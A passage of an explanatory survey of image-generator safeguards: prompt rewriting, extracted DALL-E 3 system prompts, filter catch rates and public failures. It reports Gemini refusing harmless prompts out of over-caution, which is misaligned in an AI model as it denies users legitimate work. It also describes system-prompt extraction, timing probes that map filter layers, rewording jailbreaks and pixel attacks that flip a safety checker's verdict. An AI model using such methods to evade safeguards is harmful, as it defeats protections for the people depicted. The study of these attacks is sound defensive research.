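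In 2023, DALL-E 3's red teamers saw little risk in its scientific pictures, partly because they were inaccurate. For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested whether the generator could answer hard questions in biology and cybersecurity. It asked for pictures containing both written reasoning and a final answer, and graded the answer. Neither Images 2.5 model reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", but as a precaution OpenAI checks every uploaded and finished picture for dangerous biological information. OpenAI says this check performs about as well as its equivalent for text, but doesn't give the rates.

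Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026 and can also make short animations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Animations give an image filter more to check, since forbidden content may appear in only a few frames. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6.

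## Prompt rewriting measured from outside

Outsiders first found signs of prompt rewriting in DALL-E 2, more than a year before OpenAI described the practice in the DALL-E 3 system card.

### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people more diverse. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique was applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not publish the starting share, so it could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

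On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio, a Twitter user, asked DALL-E 2 for a sign that spells something but left out the word. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that he got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Baio concluded that OpenAI's software was adding demographic words to some prompts, whereas a user might have assumed that OpenAI had corrected the generator. Because his request ended where the sign's text should have been, the generator drew the added word on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported the same practice and called it covert.

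Offert and Phan repeated the test in October 2023 with a lawyer holding an unfinished sign. The generated sign had garbled letters, which they interpret as "East Asia" in the journal version of their article, *A sign that spells* (2024). DALL-E 2 often misspelled words, so some of this evidence depends on how one reads the letters.

It is far more likely that OpenAI added the words to the prompts than that they came from the training pictures, because OpenAI had just announced a technique for prompts like these. Many people photographed with signs are protesters, and protest signs often mention race or gender, but that would not easily explain a lawyer with a sign about East Asia. The sign pictures cannot show how often OpenAI added words or which ones it used.

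Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". In their view, the company hid the generator's bias because it was bad for business. Someone who wants a varied group of firefighters may not care how the variety came about, but the bias returns whenever the added words are missing. The method also may not have covered every prompt. Offert and Phan cite a 2023 study that found that the people in DALL-E 2's pictures for prompts such as "CEO" looked white and male 97% of the time. Unless those pictures were made before the change, the technique had done little for those prompts.

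### The instructions that users extracted from DALL-E 3

In DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote prompts according to a system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a language model before the conversation starts. ChatGPT printed its instructions when users asked for them, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published the text. Villa and colleagues extracted later versions on 29 July 2024, one from ChatGPT and one from OpenAI's API.

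| Subject | ChatGPT, 2023 | ChatGPT, July 2024 | API, July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity | Specify each person's descent and gender | No rule | Specify each person's descent and gender, with every descent equally likely |
| Public figures | Suggest other ideas, but also silently replace names with generic descriptions | Draw someone of similar gender and physique who does not look like them | Do not draw them, name them or hint at them |
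| Recent artists | Describe the style instead of naming the artist | Describe the style instead of naming the artist | Do not imitate them |
| Copyrighted characters | No ban | Describe a clearly different character | Do not name or describe them |

A language model can invent plausible instructions, so the text needs checking. The Decoder found that ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, which makes invention unlikely, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the text. The rules also fit faults OpenAI had found in its own tests. One rule limits ChatGPT to adjusting descriptions of humans, and early versions had added people to a scene of potato kings. Another limits the description of a public figure to gender and physique, whereas the rewritten Mandela prompt had also kept his age, race and profession.

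It is much harder to show that the text is complete. The Decoder's copy numbers its rules from 1 to 5 and then jumps to 7, so at least the number 6 is missing. ChatGPT could also have left out the same passage every time. Villa and colleagues got inconsistent answers from the API, so they asked repeatedly and compared the results. They also suggest sending requests that break a supposed rule to see whether the language model enforces it.

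The versions could differ without any of them being false. OpenAI notes in the system card that ChatGPT and the API could have different safeguards, and the company could have changed the instructions between 2023 and 2024. The later ChatGPT text may lack the diversity rule because OpenAI deleted it or because the copy is incomplete.

Even a complete copy of ChatGPT's instructions would not be enough to predict how it handled a request. Under the 2023 version, ChatGPT was supposed to suggest other ideas when someone asked for a politician, but also to replace names silently, and it could not do both for the same request. The instructions also don't cover the separate blocklists and filters, so Villa and colleagues had to study those another way.

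### What the waiting times showed

Each layer a request passes through adds to the wait, and generating the image adds the most, so the time before a refusal gives a rough idea of how far the request got.

Villa and colleagues tested 25 words and names that DALL-E 2 refused, including the names of political leaders, along with a slightly altered version of each. DALL-E 2 refused every original within 0.25 seconds and took longer than that to refuse each altered version. The fast refusals suggest a blocklist. The slower ones show that a second filter caught what the list missed, possibly by comparing embeddings, although the researchers could not determine its method.

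DALL-E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL-E 2. It also sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the same one, which a language model might do but a word list would not. Villa and colleagues inferred that the language model rewrote the prompt first and that a text filter then judged the rewritten version. A slow filter running before the language model could explain the longer wait, but it would not easily explain the inconsistent refusals.

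Most of DALL-E 3's refusals arrived within five seconds. A small group came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a finished picture. Villa and colleagues think an image filter caused these late refusals.

A flaw in ChatGPT's website allowed a closer check. The site sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser as the language model wrote it, although it did not display the text, so the researchers could time rewriting and drawing separately. In 362 harmless requests, a cut-off of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with only five mistakes. Of the 40 error messages they then collected, those citing the content policy generally came early enough to have come from a text filter, while those reporting an unspecified problem all came after the cut-off, when a picture should have existed.

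An unspecified problem could be an ordinary malfunction, so timing alone does not prove that an image filter existed. However, OpenAI's system card lists one, and the late refusals are consistent with a filter at the end of the chain. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in October 2024.

They also sent 84 harmful prompts to both systems. DALL-E 2 refused 26 and DALL-E 3 refused 29, but only 18 prompts were refused by both. From the rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 had turned into pictures, the researchers gave DALL-E 2 the 100 that sounded most harmful, and it refused 23. OpenAI evidently did not reuse DALL-E 2's filters unchanged in DALL-E 3.

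Villa and colleagues suggest hiding the order of the layers from attackers by delaying each refusal until it takes as long as a typical successful request. But people whose innocent prompts are refused would then have to wait ten seconds or more to learn that they need to rephrase.

### How much milder the prompts became

Rewriting can also weaken a harmful request without refusing it, which Villa and colleagues call prompt softening. They measured it with OpenAI's moderation service, the Moderation API, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They combined the scores into one number, the length of the list when drawn as an arrow:

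size = √(score₁² + score₂² + … + score₁₁²)

change = (size after rewriting − size before) / size before × 100%

Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 for violence, 0.8 for self-harm and 0 for everything else. The combined size of these scores is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. If rewriting lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.4, the size falls to 0.5, a change of −50%. The cosine similarity between the original and new lists of scores is 1, because the ratio of violence to self-harm has not changed.

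Villa and colleagues tested 42 harmful English prompts, each with three different lead-ins, and report that DALL-E 3 accepted 33 "in total". That is 79% if they counted prompts, or 26% if they counted all 126 combinations of prompt and lead-in. Among the 33, the harm score fell by a mean of 64% and a median of 84%. The mean is lower because some prompts' scores fell very little or rose.

These figures probably exaggerate how much rewriting softened harmful requests, because they cover only accepted ones. A later filter was more likely to refuse prompts that were still harsh after rewriting, and refused prompts were left out of the average.

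A milder prompt can still produce a harmful picture. In the researchers' example, a request for a photograph of a starving child with broken bones became a request for a sad, malnourished young person "with visible fractures", in a picture that inspires empathy. The rewritten prompt's harm score was 98% lower, but the subject was nearly the same, and a picture of it could be almost as distressing.

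The score measures wording, which is an unreliable guide to what the generator will draw. OpenAI's red teamers found that harmless words can describe forbidden content, and the company's mislabelled training pictures showed that harmful words can be attached to harmless content. A percentage fall can also mislead when the starting score is low. The moderation service flagged only 363 of the full set of 3,402 requests (including translations into other languages) as harmful, so many scores were probably low before any rewriting.

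A direct test would ask people to judge pictures from both the original and the rewritten prompts without knowing which was which.

Villa and colleagues also found that the safeguards worked less well when the language model and the generator interpreted a sentence differently, and in some languages with little training text. In those languages, DALL-E 3 produced up to about 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as in English.

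### Whether DALL-E 3 used the moderation service

Villa and colleagues sent their prompts separately to the moderation service and compared its results with what DALL-E 3 did. They concluded that the service did not appear to influence DALL-E 3's refusals, although the system card lists it among the prompt filters.

| Verdict of the moderation service | DALL-E 3 refused | DALL-E 3 drew a picture |
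| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 344 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 1,308 | 1,731 |

They base their argument on the 19 prompts the service flagged and DALL-E 3 accepted. They also found that the service flagged 11 rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 had already drawn pictures from. These pictures would not exist if OpenAI had refused everything the service flagged.

Flags and refusals were still strongly associated, with DALL-E 3 refusing 95% of the flagged prompts and 43% of the others. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI used the service with a higher threshold than the public version, or if it used a different filter that reacted to similar wording. The flagged prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted rule out only the simplest arrangement, in which every flag leads to a refusal.

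The study and the system card do not conflict. OpenAI's statement concerns conversations in ChatGPT, whereas Villa and colleagues apparently ran this large test through the API, which does not go through ChatGPT. The card also dates from October 2023, and the researchers were still testing in the second half of 2024. Their criticism of OpenAI for not using public moderation tools goes beyond their evidence.

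### Shadow prompting and the case for telling users

Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, named the practice after the shadow ban, in which a social network lets people post but hides their posts from others. Similarly, users can type what they like, but the generator receives a different prompt. Salvaggio accepts that this is often harmless or helpful, for example when a description of a style replaces a living artist's name. He objects to the secrecy and to vague rules, such as the one against "offensive" imagery in the extracted instructions, which leaves the language model to decide who might take offence.

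He recommends that companies disclose when they rewrite prompts, do so secretly only in rare cases, and give independent researchers access to data about the rewriting. He adapts these recommendations from a report on shadow bans by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group.

Disclosure has a practical use. DALL-E 2's technique applied only when a prompt specified neither race nor gender, so a user who needed a particular person could avoid it by adding a word or two, but only someone who knew the rule would think to do so. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that the changes interfered with results that were "meant to be specific".

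Hidden rewriting also makes image generators harder to study. Salvaggio had found that DALL-E 2 would draw men kissing men but refused to draw women kissing women. He inferred that OpenAI expected the request about women to produce pornography. When rewriting is hidden, a researcher can no longer tell whether an odd picture comes from the generator's training or from words added to the prompt.

There are arguments for hiding prompt rewriting from users. Salvaggio concedes that people cannot easily work around a change they don't know about. Villa and colleagues recommend that neither the API nor ChatGPT reveal the rewritten prompt, because attackers can use it to study the safeguards. They also recommend deleting it from the language model's record of the conversation once the generator has used it, except when a user asks for variations on a picture.

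Their concern is strongest for edits that enforce a ban, such as removing a politician's name. It hardly applies to diversity edits, since learning that a word such as "female" was added to a request for a firefighter doesn't help anyone get a forbidden picture. A provider could show users the diversity edits and, for any others, say only that it changed the prompt for policy reasons.

OpenAI did not always show users the rewritten prompt. In December 2023, Offert and Phan could read it in the interface, and saw that the rewriting had changed their lawyer to a "young East Asian male lawyer" and their unfinished sign to a blank one. Villa and colleagues later reported that ChatGPT's interface did not display the rewritten text.

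### Side effects of demographic words

Demographic words in a prompt can change more than the people in the picture. OpenAI had noticed that one added word altered the background of a park scene. *DebiasPI* (2025), a study of reducing bias by changing prompts, found a larger effect when its researchers gave DALL-E 3 a list of races, or of races and genders, to choose from. In 93 of 200 pictures, the generator drew two panels, with the left or top one showing a person before career success and the other showing a person after it. Some of these pictures showed two people of different race or gender instead of the same person twice.

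The two people differed in skin tone in 14 of the pictures, and the successful person had the lighter skin in all 14. If either person were equally likely to be lighter, this would happen about once in 16,000 tries. The prompts were meant to reduce bias, but they produced a new form of it in these pictures.

The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, so the result does not measure OpenAI's own edits. DALL-E 3 normally rewrote the prompts it received, which makes it hard to tell whether the language model or the generator introduced the two panels.

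### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Morris (2024) reported on 22 February, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, that critics including Elon Musk had called Google "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

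Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, apologised the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to make pictures of any group. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused prompts that were not offensive.

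In giving these two causes, Google did not say that it rewrote prompts, so its account does not establish that rewriting produced the historical errors. "Tuned" could mean that Google trained the generator further, but it could also refer to rewriting, since OpenAI used the word for changes to the instructions that ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts.

Rewriting could have produced such pictures. A request for Vikings implies a race without naming one, so a rule that looks only for explicit words would add a random ethnicity. The instructions that Villa and colleagues extracted from OpenAI's API five months later had this weakness, since they specified every descent with equal probability and made no exception for history. The 2023 ChatGPT instructions at least required the model's choices to be "grounded in reality".

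Prompt rewriting probably did not cause the refusals to draw white people, because adding words to a prompt changes the picture but does not by itself block the request. Raghavan's explanation, that the model was over-cautious, fits better. If Google had returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, as Microsoft did, users could have checked whether the rewriting caused the historical errors.

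## Word lists, prompt filters and image filters compared in controlled tests

Midjourney's users, OpenAI's evaluators and outside researchers each tested image generators with their own requests, so nobody can rank the filters from their results. In a controlled comparison, every filter judges the same collection of prompts or pictures, which people have labeled as forbidden or harmless. Jin and colleagues compared prompt filters and image filters this way.

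Jin had five people label the material and used the majority label, which often differed from the earlier one. Many studies test filters on the 4,703 prompts that Schramowski collected to see how often generators produce inappropriate pictures. Jin's annotators judged 36.3% of these prompts harmless or irrelevant and put another 35.1% under copyright, a category missing from the original labels. Schramowski's own results don't depend on how the prompts are labelled, because he counted inappropriate pictures, and a harmless prompt can lead to one. But a prompt filter that let many of his prompts through may have been right to do so.

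### Prompt filters

The table applies the rates that Jin and colleagues measured to a hypothetical service that receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them forbidden. The blocklist is a public list of sexual and offensive words. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, and the researchers tested each with and without example prompts in its instructions.

| Prompt filter | Catch rate | False-block rate | Forbidden requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
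| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | 15.6% | 1.55% | 16 | 153 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.14% | 44 | 14 |
| Best small classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 83 | 1,447 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 84 | 1,362 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 77 | 661 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 91 | 5,426 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 87 | 2,840 |

The public blocklist wrongly blocks nearly ten harmless requests for every forbidden one it stops. GPT-4o-mini stops five times as many forbidden requests but blocks nine times as many harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service stops more forbidden requests than the blocklist and blocks fewer harmless ones, so a developer who can use it has little reason to rely on a blocklist alone. Midjourney's moderators kept adjusting their own list, and it may have done better than the public one.

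The small classifier did about as well as GPT-4o-mini. Jin and colleagues suggest using language models to write training data for such classifiers, which could run quickly and cheaply.

Adding examples to the instructions halved the false blocks of both language models but lowered their catch rates by 4 to 7 percentage points. Some of GPT-4o's false blocks may have come from the instructions, which listed references to political figures and famous people as unsafe. A filter that applied this literally would refuse an ordinary portrait of a film star. The annotators used the same definitions but may have applied them less strictly.

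The catch rates also depend on what counts as forbidden:

| Subject of the prompt | Blocklist | OpenAI's moderation service | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity or sex | 30.5% | 69.7% | 89.8% | 92.5% |
| Physical harm or violence | 20.9% | 50.3% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Hate | 9.6% | 51.3% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Politics or disinformation | 6.3% | 15.6% | 65.1% | 93.7% |
| Copyright | 11.5% | 5.1% | 56.2% | 88.2% |

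The moderation service caught 69.7% of the sexual prompts but only 5.1% of the copyright prompts, perhaps because OpenAI did not build it to detect copyrighted characters. Its overall rate of 43.8% therefore understates its usefulness to a company that mainly wants to stop sexual pictures. The blocklist missed more than two-thirds of the sexual prompts, even though listed words should help most with that subject.

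In the published results, Llama-Guard-3, a language model built for moderation, caught none of the forbidden prompts and blocked none of the harmless ones. This is probably due to a fault in the test. A filter that passes everything would be 63.5% accurate on this collection, but the published accuracy is 68.1%, so the figures cannot all be correct.

Of the forbidden prompts, 2,000 came from a published evasion method. GPT-4o-mini caught about 93% of these and 79% of the others (calculated from the rates for each subject). Prompts designed to get past one filter may be easy for another to catch, so these results don't show how well GPT-4o-mini would catch prompts designed to evade it.

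### Image filters

For image filters, Jin and colleagues collected 6,000 harmless and 5,439 forbidden pictures from ten generators. Here GPT-4o was clearly the best:

| Image filter | Catch rate | False-block rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector, retrained version | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
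| Microsoft's Azure image moderation | 21.4% | 0.12% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.30% |

The Multihead Detector and Q16 are small classifiers built on CLIP. Llava Guard, like GPT-4o, accepts both pictures and text, but it took 12.6 seconds per picture.

GPT-4o wrongly blocked more than half of the harmless prompts but only 2.9% of the harmless pictures. One likely reason is that a cautious filter has to guess from a prompt what the generator will draw, and has less to guess once the picture exists. GPT-4o also had an advantage over the other filters because its instructions listed nearly the same kinds of forbidden content that the annotators used. The smaller classifiers had learned other definitions, so some of their apparent misses may be disagreements about what counts as forbidden.

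The 4.0% for OpenAI's moderation service is suspiciously low. Jin and colleagues also report the probability that each filter scores a random forbidden picture higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the service got 0.504, so lowering its threshold would hardly have helped. By contrast, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), which compares the safety of two kinds of generator, tested a service on 400 generated pictures and reports that it agreed with human judgement 89.2% of the time. The paper calls this service the Moderation API, which is OpenAI's name for its own.

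If both studies used the same service, differences in their rules and pictures may explain part of the gap. Agreement also counts harmless pictures that were correctly passed, so it can be high even when the catch rate is low. But the near-random score makes an error in the test quite likely, so the 4.0% is weak evidence against the service.

### How much the Stable Diffusion safety checker catches

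Jin and colleagues list the safety checker among the filters they evaluated but publish no result for it. The 40% catch rate in *Adversarial Nibbler* came from one set of contest pictures, and other studies give a fuller account.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some AI-generated, and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 subjects. They scored the checker only on sexual pictures, the subject it was built for, and they report an F1 score instead of a catch rate. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of blocked pictures that really were forbidden:

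F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The checker's F1 score was 0.833 on the web pictures and 0.727 on the AI-generated ones. Because precision cannot exceed 1, the catch rate is at least F1 / (2 − F1), which is 71% for the web pictures and 57% for the AI-generated ones.

On the web pictures, only GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, scored higher than the checker. On the AI-generated pictures, four of the six other filters that could detect sexual content scored higher than it. The pictures that the checker and two other filters missed included nudity in an artistic style and grids of several small pictures. A grid is an extreme case of dilution, because one embedding has to represent four or more pictures.

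The checker did worse when the unsafe pictures also covered other subjects. *DiffGuard* (2024) cites an earlier test by Qu's group in which the checker caught 52% of the unsafe pictures, with a precision of 59% and an accuracy of 75%. These figures imply that it wrongly blocked roughly 15% of the harmless pictures.

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a study of successive Stable Diffusion versions, found that the checker classified 80.2% of 1,992 labelled pictures correctly. A filter that passed everything would have scored 85.2%, because only 295 of the pictures were unsafe. The checker made about 394 mistakes, so even if it missed all 295 unsafe pictures, it wrongly blocked at least 99 others, or 5.8% of the harmless pictures. If it caught 52% of the unsafe pictures, as in the earlier test, it wrongly blocked about 15% of the harmless ones, which also matches that test. The study dropped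 every picture on which its two annotators disagreed, so the checker was not tested on the hardest cases.

Agreement was lowest in the newest test, where the checker matched people's judgments on 59.0% of the 400 pictures in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. Those pictures came from newer generators, and the unsafe ones probably included violence and hate, which the checker ignores. In a mixed collection, the checker probably catches about half of what people call unsafe, and more when the unsafe pictures are all sexual.

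Qu and colleagues also used each filter's weights to calculate alterations to pictures that people would not notice but that were meant to change the filter's verdict. The most effective attack reversed the checker's verdict on essentially every picture. This weakness matters most for a service that uses a published classifier to check uploaded pictures, because the uploader controls every pixel and can download the same classifier to prepare the picture.

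### Two filters in a row

The number of wrong blocks depends greatly on which two filters a service combines. The table covers the same 10,000 requests, assuming that the filters' errors are independent and that every forbidden request would produce a forbidden picture.

| Prompt filter | Image filter | Forbidden requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
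| GPT-4o-mini | Multihead Detector | 93 | 1,719 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | GPT-4o | 92 | 301 |

A permissive prompt filter followed by a strong image filter looks much better than the reverse, because it stops almost as many forbidden requests and wrongly blocks less than a fifth as many harmless ones. However, the service pays to generate pictures it then throws away, and it must run a large model on every finished picture. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to have GPT-4V check 1,000 pictures. At that price, checking the 4 billion pictures that OpenAI says its users make weekly would cost $80 million a week. Such checks have probably become cheaper since, and OpenAI now runs a model on every finished picture.

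Jin and colleagues tested one real combination of filters, the first pair in the table, against five published evasion methods. They applied the methods to 400 forbidden prompts and sent the results to seven open-weight generators. Two of the methods got past both filters in about 50% to 59% of tries, but no method produced a picture that people confirmed as harmful in more than 8.25% of tries.

The first figure counts every picture that reached the user, harmless or not, while the second counts only those that people confirmed as harmful. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, one method got 228 of the 400 requests past both filters, but people confirmed only 32 of the pictures as harmful. Rewording a request until it passes the prompt filter often removes what made it forbidden, so the generator draws something harmless. The image filter also blocks some of the harmful pictures before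 they reach the user.

The 8.25% figure is uncertain. People reviewed only pictures that GPT-4o had already flagged, so the count leaves out any harmful picture that GPT-4o missed, which makes the figure too low. But the formula that Jin and colleagues used for this figure drops their own condition that the picture must match the original request, so an attacker who wanted a particular picture would have succeeded less often.

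For the other three methods, the share of requests that passed both filters equals the share that GPT-4o judged harmful on all seven generators. This would mean that all 367 pictures that got through were harmful, which is unlikely. The researchers may have counted only harmful pictures as passes for those methods.

They give no result for the 400 prompts in their original wording, so the benefit of the evasion methods is unknown. The separate tests allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o-mini missed about 19% of ordinary forbidden prompts, excluding copyright, and the Multihead Detector missed about 46% of forbidden pictures. If their errors were independent, about 9% of plain requests would get through both, nearly the same as the best evasion result. The filters had somewhat different instructions and material in the two tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that the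 evasion methods did much better than plain requests.

The researchers built this system themselves and tested no commercial service, so their results provide little evidence about Midjourney or ChatGPT. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that plain rewording still got past the filters of current systems, including Google's Gemini, with success rates of up to 74.47%.

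### Uploaded pictures with harmless instructions

With image editors, a harmless instruction can also come with a harmful picture. Yang and colleagues took the pictures for their editing test, EditSafetyBench, from *UnsafeBench*. Each picture had nine instructions, of which three were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three were to hide sensitive content, and three were harmful.

| Request | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba, hosted |
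| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% |
| Neutral instruction, harmful picture | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Instruction to hide content, harmful picture | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Neutral instruction, harmless picture | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

The figures are the shares of requests that each system blocked. Alibaba's open model blocked none.

Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked about one in five requests to hide sensitive content in harmful pictures, almost as often as they blocked neutral edits of the same pictures. A newspaper that wanted to blur the injured people in a war photograph could have its request blocked. The systems evidently react to the harmful picture and give little weight to whether the edit would make it less harmful.

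When the editing instruction was harmful, the systems allowed the edit about as often on harmless pictures as on harmful ones. Google's system allowed 13.1% of these edits on harmless pictures and 12.7% on harmful ones, and OpenAI's allowed 18.5% and 18.3%.

The high refusal rates for harmful instructions come from only three sentences, which Yang and colleagues applied to every picture. OpenAI's system refused one of them every time and allowed another 33% of the time, although OpenAI's moderation service gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that a particular word triggered the refusals, as it would with a blocklist. The system could also have recognised that one sentence was worse in a way the score didn't reflect. Either way, differently worded instructions could produce quite different rates. The rate also varied with the pictures, and on 200 everyday photographs OpenAI's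 system refused only 68.5% of the harmful instructions.

The differences between subjects do not closely match the companies' written policies. Of the three companies, only OpenAI explicitly bans political images in its policy, but its system allowed 70.4% of the edits to harmful political pictures, compared with 34.8% for Google's. For hate, OpenAI's system allowed slightly more edits to harmful pictures (68.1%) than to harmless ones (65.9%), so it seems not to have detected hateful pictures at all. Sexual pictures were the only subject that even Alibaba's hosted editor often blocked (61.9% of requests).

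Yang and colleagues did not check the returned pictures, so a system that accepted a harmful instruction may still have returned a harmless edit. The 12.9% of harmful instructions that Google's system accepted is therefore an upper limit on how often they worked. It is also debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten an existing violent photograph. Yang and colleagues count a refusal as a success, arguing that improving a harmful picture helps to spread it. That is a good reason to refuse edits to sexual abuse imagery, but a poor one for news photographs, where a refusal mostly gets in the way of legitimate work.

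## Failures and repairs in public services, 2023 to 2026

Researchers choose the requests for controlled tests in advance, but people using a public service can keep changing a request until something gets through. Companies have often learned of these gaps from journalists or campaigners. Failures at Microsoft, Midjourney and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew enough outside attention that it is roughly clear which layer failed and what the company changed.

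### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. They drew more than 45 million views before their removal, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group that shared abusive images of women. Its first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, found that the group used at least one free Microsoft tool. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* identifies the tool as Designer, an image generator.

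These images were probably made with Designer, but this has not been confirmed. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that Designer "appears to have been used". 404 Media reported that people in the group used Designer to make images of celebrities, but they may have used other tools too. Microsoft could have checked its own records, but it told 404 Media only that it was investigating.

If Designer did make the images, at least two layers failed. The tool ran on DALL-E 3, as VentureBeat notes, with Microsoft's own software around it. A prompt filter should have refused a sexual request about a famous singer, and an image filter should have caught the result however the user worded the request.

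Even a good image filter offers limited protection against a determined group, which can make many attempts and needs only one picture to spread. OpenAI's filter for DALL-E 3 caught 93.9% of the racy pictures from its early trial. If 20 such pictures reached a filter with that catch rate, and its errors were independent, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one got past it.

Microsoft changed Designer within days. The new protections included stronger filtering of text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reports that 404 Media thought the protections had worked, because users were complaining that Designer now depicted several celebrities as generic women of similar looks and ethnicity.

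A filter that refuses a prompt returns no picture, so these complaints suggest that Microsoft was also replacing celebrities' names, as ChatGPT did with public figures. This would have stopped innocent portraits of pop stars as well, which was a reasonable tradeoff for a free tool that people had just used to humiliate a real woman.

A test in February 2024 is some evidence that the repair lasted. Researchers tried to get fake pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump from Microsoft's Image Creator, the image tool in Designer, and it blocked every attempt. But Microsoft may have had a separate rule for politicians, so the result does not prove that singers were still protected.

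### Harmful pictures from harmless requests

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested the same tool on his own initiative and reported his concerns inside the company in December 2023. In January 2024 he said that weaknesses in DALL-E 3 made it easy to create violent or sexually explicit images. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that he also accused Microsoft's lawyers of blocking his attempts to warn the public.

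In March Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Fortune (2024) quotes his main concern, that Copilot Designer, as Microsoft now called the tool, could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". CNN reports that he gave sexualised images of women as an example and criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe for children.

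Jones had spent months looking for faults, so an ordinary user would probably have seen fewer of them. But CNBC reporters also got similar images from Copilot, according to Windows Central, so the results probably did not depend on his skill. Neither account includes the share of harmless requests that went wrong.

A prompt filter cannot catch this fault, because the request contains nothing to refuse. The company has to repair the generator or check the finished picture. OpenAI had found the same fault in early versions of DALL-E 3 and responded with an image filter and a second attempt steered away from the unwanted content. But OpenAI described that method only for racy pictures, and some of the pictures Jones reported were violent.

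Microsoft blocked more words. HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* reports that "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis, produced a warning that repeated attempts could lead to suspension. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that Microsoft also blocked a misspelling of one of the phrases.

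Midjourney had similarly banned anatomical terms. Microsoft's ban stopped the pictures those phrases had produced, but it also stopped a student making a poster for a debate on abortion. Microsoft also banned a misspelling, which shows that it expected people to try variants, and a blocklist needs a separate entry for each one.

On 11 March, days after Jones's letter became public, Stuff (2024) reported that Copilot Designer could still make questionable images and easily infringe copyright despite the ban. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its controls.

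Jones had asked Microsoft to go further and withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, but Microsoft refused. Google, by contrast, had just stopped Gemini from drawing people. Withdrawing a feature is the only repair certain to work at once, but it takes the feature away from everyone who uses it properly. Jones did not show how often the fault occurred, so it is unclear from his evidence whether it was common enough to justify withdrawal.

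### Auditing election pictures

In February 2024, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) audited Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio, giving them all the same prompts to compare them.

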